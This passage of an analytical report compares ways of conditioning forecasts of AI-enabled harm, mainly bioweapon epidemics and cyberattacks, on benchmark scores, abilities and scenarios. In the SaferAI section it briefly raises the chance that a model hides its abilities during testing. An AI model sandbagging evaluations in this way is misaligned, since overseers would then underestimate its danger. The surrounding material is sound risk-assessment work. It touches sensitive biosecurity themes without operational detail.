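Righetti's estimate for lone attackers assumes that AI enables 10 percentage points more science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. The estimate applies however AI provides this help, whether through written instructions or a headset that gives live guidance.

The estimate comes from multiplying six factors:

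- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could make the virus in a lab
- the share who could also get past real-world obstacles, such as screening of DNA orders and the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates most of these separately for biologists with a lab-based doctorate, for science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else. Meeting the condition raises the graduates' chance of success in the lab from 1% to 11%. Righetti also assumes that the biologists' chance doubles to 40%, and that graduates become twice as likely to try because they expect to succeed. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic stays at 20%. Together, these changes raise the yearly risk from 0.15% to about 1%.

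Anyone who disagrees with one factor can change it and keep the rest. Six subject experts and five superforecasters did this, and their median estimates were lower than Righetti's, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read a draft of the reasoning first, which may have brought their answers closer to Righetti's.

Their uncertainty grew at each stage. The range for the number of capable people spanned a factor of about 10, the range for the chance of an epidemic a factor of about 100, and the range for expected deaths a factor of about 1,000. Basing the condition on ability avoids having to interpret a test score, but the most uncertain steps still lie between the ability and the harm.

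It is also hard to show that the condition has been met. Righetti proposes a three-month trial in which graduates try to produce an influenza strain, and a separate study in which judges appointed by the US national security community score attack plans. Nobody seems to have run either in this form. The Active Site trial used a harmless virus, and its three core tasks cover only part of the process. Without the full trial, experts would have to argue about whether AI had provided the ability.

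### A broad scenario of AI progress

Forecasters can also describe how advanced AI has become overall, without naming particular abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that did this. In the survey's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

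The survey asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The risk under rapid progress is about 12 times the risk under slow progress by 2030 but only five times by 2050, presumably because AI in the slow scenario has time to catch up. Leaked answers to one test would hardly affect an estimate like this, and experts can account for dangers that no benchmark covers. But the estimate does little to help a company decide which safeguards a particular model needs.

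People may also find it difficult to agree on which scenario has happened. In an earlier survey, the same panel estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that the institute reported these percentages as probabilities, which can be very different. Someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "slow" should answer 30% for "rapid", but thinks there is almost no chance that "rapid" will win the vote.

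If the institute settles the 2026 scenarios by the same kind of vote, the result will come too late to help anyone use the forecast for 2030.

### What a better condition costs

The estimates below concern different harms and periods, so their sizes aren't comparable.

| Condition | Example and estimate | Cost of checking it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | A model matches the top virologists: 1.5% in 2028 | Low for each new model | Whether the score reflects a dangerous ability |
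| Effect on people | 25% of novices succeed with AI, 5% without: 0.7% in 2028 | About $2 million and many months | Whether the result applies to newer models and other users |
| Ability | 10 points more graduates could make a virus, with help planning attacks: about 1% a year | A longer trial and a panel of judges | Who would try, and whether the virus would spread |
| Broad scenario | Rapid AI progress by 2030: 5% by 2050 | Years of waiting, then a judgment | Which abilities would cause the harm |

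Tying a risk estimate to a condition closer to the harm removes some of the guesswork, but finding out whether the condition has been met takes longer and usually costs more. Broad scenarios are an exception to the higher cost, since a vote on whether one has happened is cheap. For a decision about a particular model, it makes sense to use both a score and an ability. The score can prompt a trial or temporary safeguards within days, while the risk estimate depends on the ability and changes as better evidence arrives.

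### Splitting the scenario into parts

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published a method that still relies on benchmarks but replaces one large question with many smaller ones. They developed it for cyberattacks and think it could work for biological weapons too. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and method, which gave 560 combinations in their hacking example. They keep a small set that is plausible and shows the main ways AI could help.
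2. Split each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage.
3. Estimate each parameter for attackers who make little or no use of AI, based on past attacks.
4. Give each parameter an indicator, normally the benchmark whose tasks most resemble that part of the attack. The best models must still score well below the maximum on it.
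5. Ask experts for the parameter's value at about five levels of AI capability. Each level is a benchmark task that an imagined model solves more than nine times in ten, while it mostly fails at anything harder. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and revise them. Analysts fill in the values between levels.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. Each run draws a value for every parameter and calculates the total harm. Many runs together give a range of outcomes, such as the chance that damage exceeds a certain sum in a year.

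Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, and each attack must get through three stages with success rates of 40%, 25% and 50%. That gives five successful attacks a year. Based on a new model's scores, an analyst estimates that each group will make eight attempts and that the middle stage will succeed 40% of the time, which raises the total to 12.8. If the model turns out to have seen the answers to the benchmark for the middle stage, the analyst can return that stage to 25% and get eight successful attacks. The increase in attempts stays in the estimate because it rests on different evidence.

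The method also removes some other weaknesses of a single-score condition. It covers a range of scores, so the estimate doesn't become useless once a model passes one level. Experts also know what access to assume. Some of the method's predictions can be checked. For example, one of SaferAI's models predicts many more ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI saturates BountyBench, another hacking benchmark, and security companies should be able to see whether that happens.

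The main weakness is that experts still have to infer from a solved task what else a model can do, which caused the split between the two groups in SaferAI's earlier Cybench study. The method reveals little about models that have saturated a benchmark, and it uses only one benchmark for each parameter. If a model hides its abilities during testing, every parameter could be too low at once. The simulation also leaves out some links between parameters, such as the chance that more people will attempt an attack once it becomes easier.

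Completing one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who understand both AI and the relevant field. In biology, there may be very few such experts.

### The virology question, rewritten

The original question asked for the risk of an epidemic in 2028 if AI matched the top team of virologists in early 2026. A more durable version could specify the following:

- Score: by 31 March 2026, a general-purpose model does at least as well on the 322-question VCT as the best of five teams of virologists. The organisers measure the teams' scores before the experts answer. The model gets one attempt at each question, with no internet access and its filters off.
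- Excluded routes: the result doesn't count if the model has seen the answers, if its developer trained it on close copies of the questions, or if it does well with the questions hidden.
- Second test: a different organisation gives the model to 50 novices, and at least half of them produce a workable design for assembling a harmless piece of DNA.
- Ability (C): by the start of 2028, some available model would increase the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by at least 10 percentage points, given a working lab and three months.
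- Harm (H): an epidemic in 2028 that someone starts on purpose and that kills more than 100,000 people.
- Safeguards: experts estimate the risk twice. They first assume that all models with the ability are closed and well protected, and that the law requires DNA companies to screen orders. They then assume that anyone can download such a model and that screening is voluntary.
- Expiry: the link between the score and the ability lapses 12 months after a model meets the condition. The estimates of harm lapse at the end of 2028.
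- Evidence that would change the answer: experts say in advance how likely the ability would be if a trial of about 150 novices found no significant benefit, and if it found 25% success with AI and 5% without.

Condition S now means that a model reaches the score without using an excluded route and passes the second test. Each expert estimates P(C|S), then P(H|C) for both sets of safeguards, and P(H|not C). The organisers use the formula from the worked example to combine each expert's answers before taking the median, because medians of the separate answers may not be consistent with one another.

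An analyst who has separate answers for P(C|S) and P(H|C) can also work out how far each expert should revise their risk estimate after a disappointing trial, which is impossible from the 1.5% alone.

The second test has to provide a different kind of evidence. SecureBio also has a written test about human pathogens, on which expert biologists had a median score below 31%. Every model Reflection AI evaluated scored between 48.3% and 61% on it, so requiring a pass on that test as well would not have excluded any of them.

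In the earlier example, 80% of models with the ability pass the test, as do 20% of those without it, so one pass raised the chance of the ability from 20% to 50%. A pass on a second, independent test of the same quality would raise it to 80%, but if the two tests always give the same result, it stays at 50%. In the post for METR, Righetti notes that many benchmark scores appear to be highly correlated, even across different fields.

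### How the new wording would have worked in 2025

The original wording left it unclear whether o3's result counted as early. The new version says "by 31 March 2026", so a result from April 2025 counts. The list of excluded routes probably wouldn't have ruled it out, since o3 seems to have reached the score mainly through broad improvement, but someone would still have needed to run the checks.

The models of the time would probably have failed the second test, because only 29 of the 77 people with AI (38%) in the laboratory trial produced a workable DNA design. The condition would then still have been unmet in the summer of 2025, and nobody could have used the forecast to claim that the risk had already risen fivefold, although the models could still have been unsafe.

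However, a good second test is easy to choose with hindsight. In early 2025, the organisers might have required a model to come close to experts on ProtocolQA, which o3 did. Or they might have asked whether AI at least doubled novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems, which models of that period did easily. The result depends heavily on which test the organisers choose, so they should explain their choice before anyone makes a forecast.

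Suppose they had chosen a test that o3 passed. With the figures from the worked example, the estimate would have started at 1.5%, based on a 50% chance of the ability. The experts might have recorded in advance that a trial finding no significant benefit would lower that chance to 38%. When the trial's results appeared in February 2026, the estimate would have fallen to 1.2% without a new survey. People could still have argued that 38% was wrong, but the experts would have chosen it before knowing the result.

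The link between the score and the ability would have expired in April 2026. By then GPT-5.5 had scored well above o3, and the original experts' view of a model that only just matched the best team was becoming less relevant. But an expiry date is useful only if someone has agreed to fund the next survey.

The estimates of P(H|C) would still have been usable, because they don't depend on what a VCT score means. Suppose a new survey in late 2026 put the chance that the ability exists at 40%, and the original experts had estimated that, if it does, the risk is 1% with strong safeguards and 2.8% without them. If the risk is 0.2% when the ability doesn't exist, the overall estimate would be about 0.5% with strong safeguards and 1.2% without them. If an open model such as Beam turned out to have the ability, analysts would know to use the higher figure.

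The new version asks each expert for six numbers instead of one. Scenarios that concern the same ability can share the three estimates of harm, so each extra test of that ability needs only its own P(C|S) and the two revisions agreed in advance. Without this sharing, the original survey's 13 scenarios would require too many estimates from each expert.
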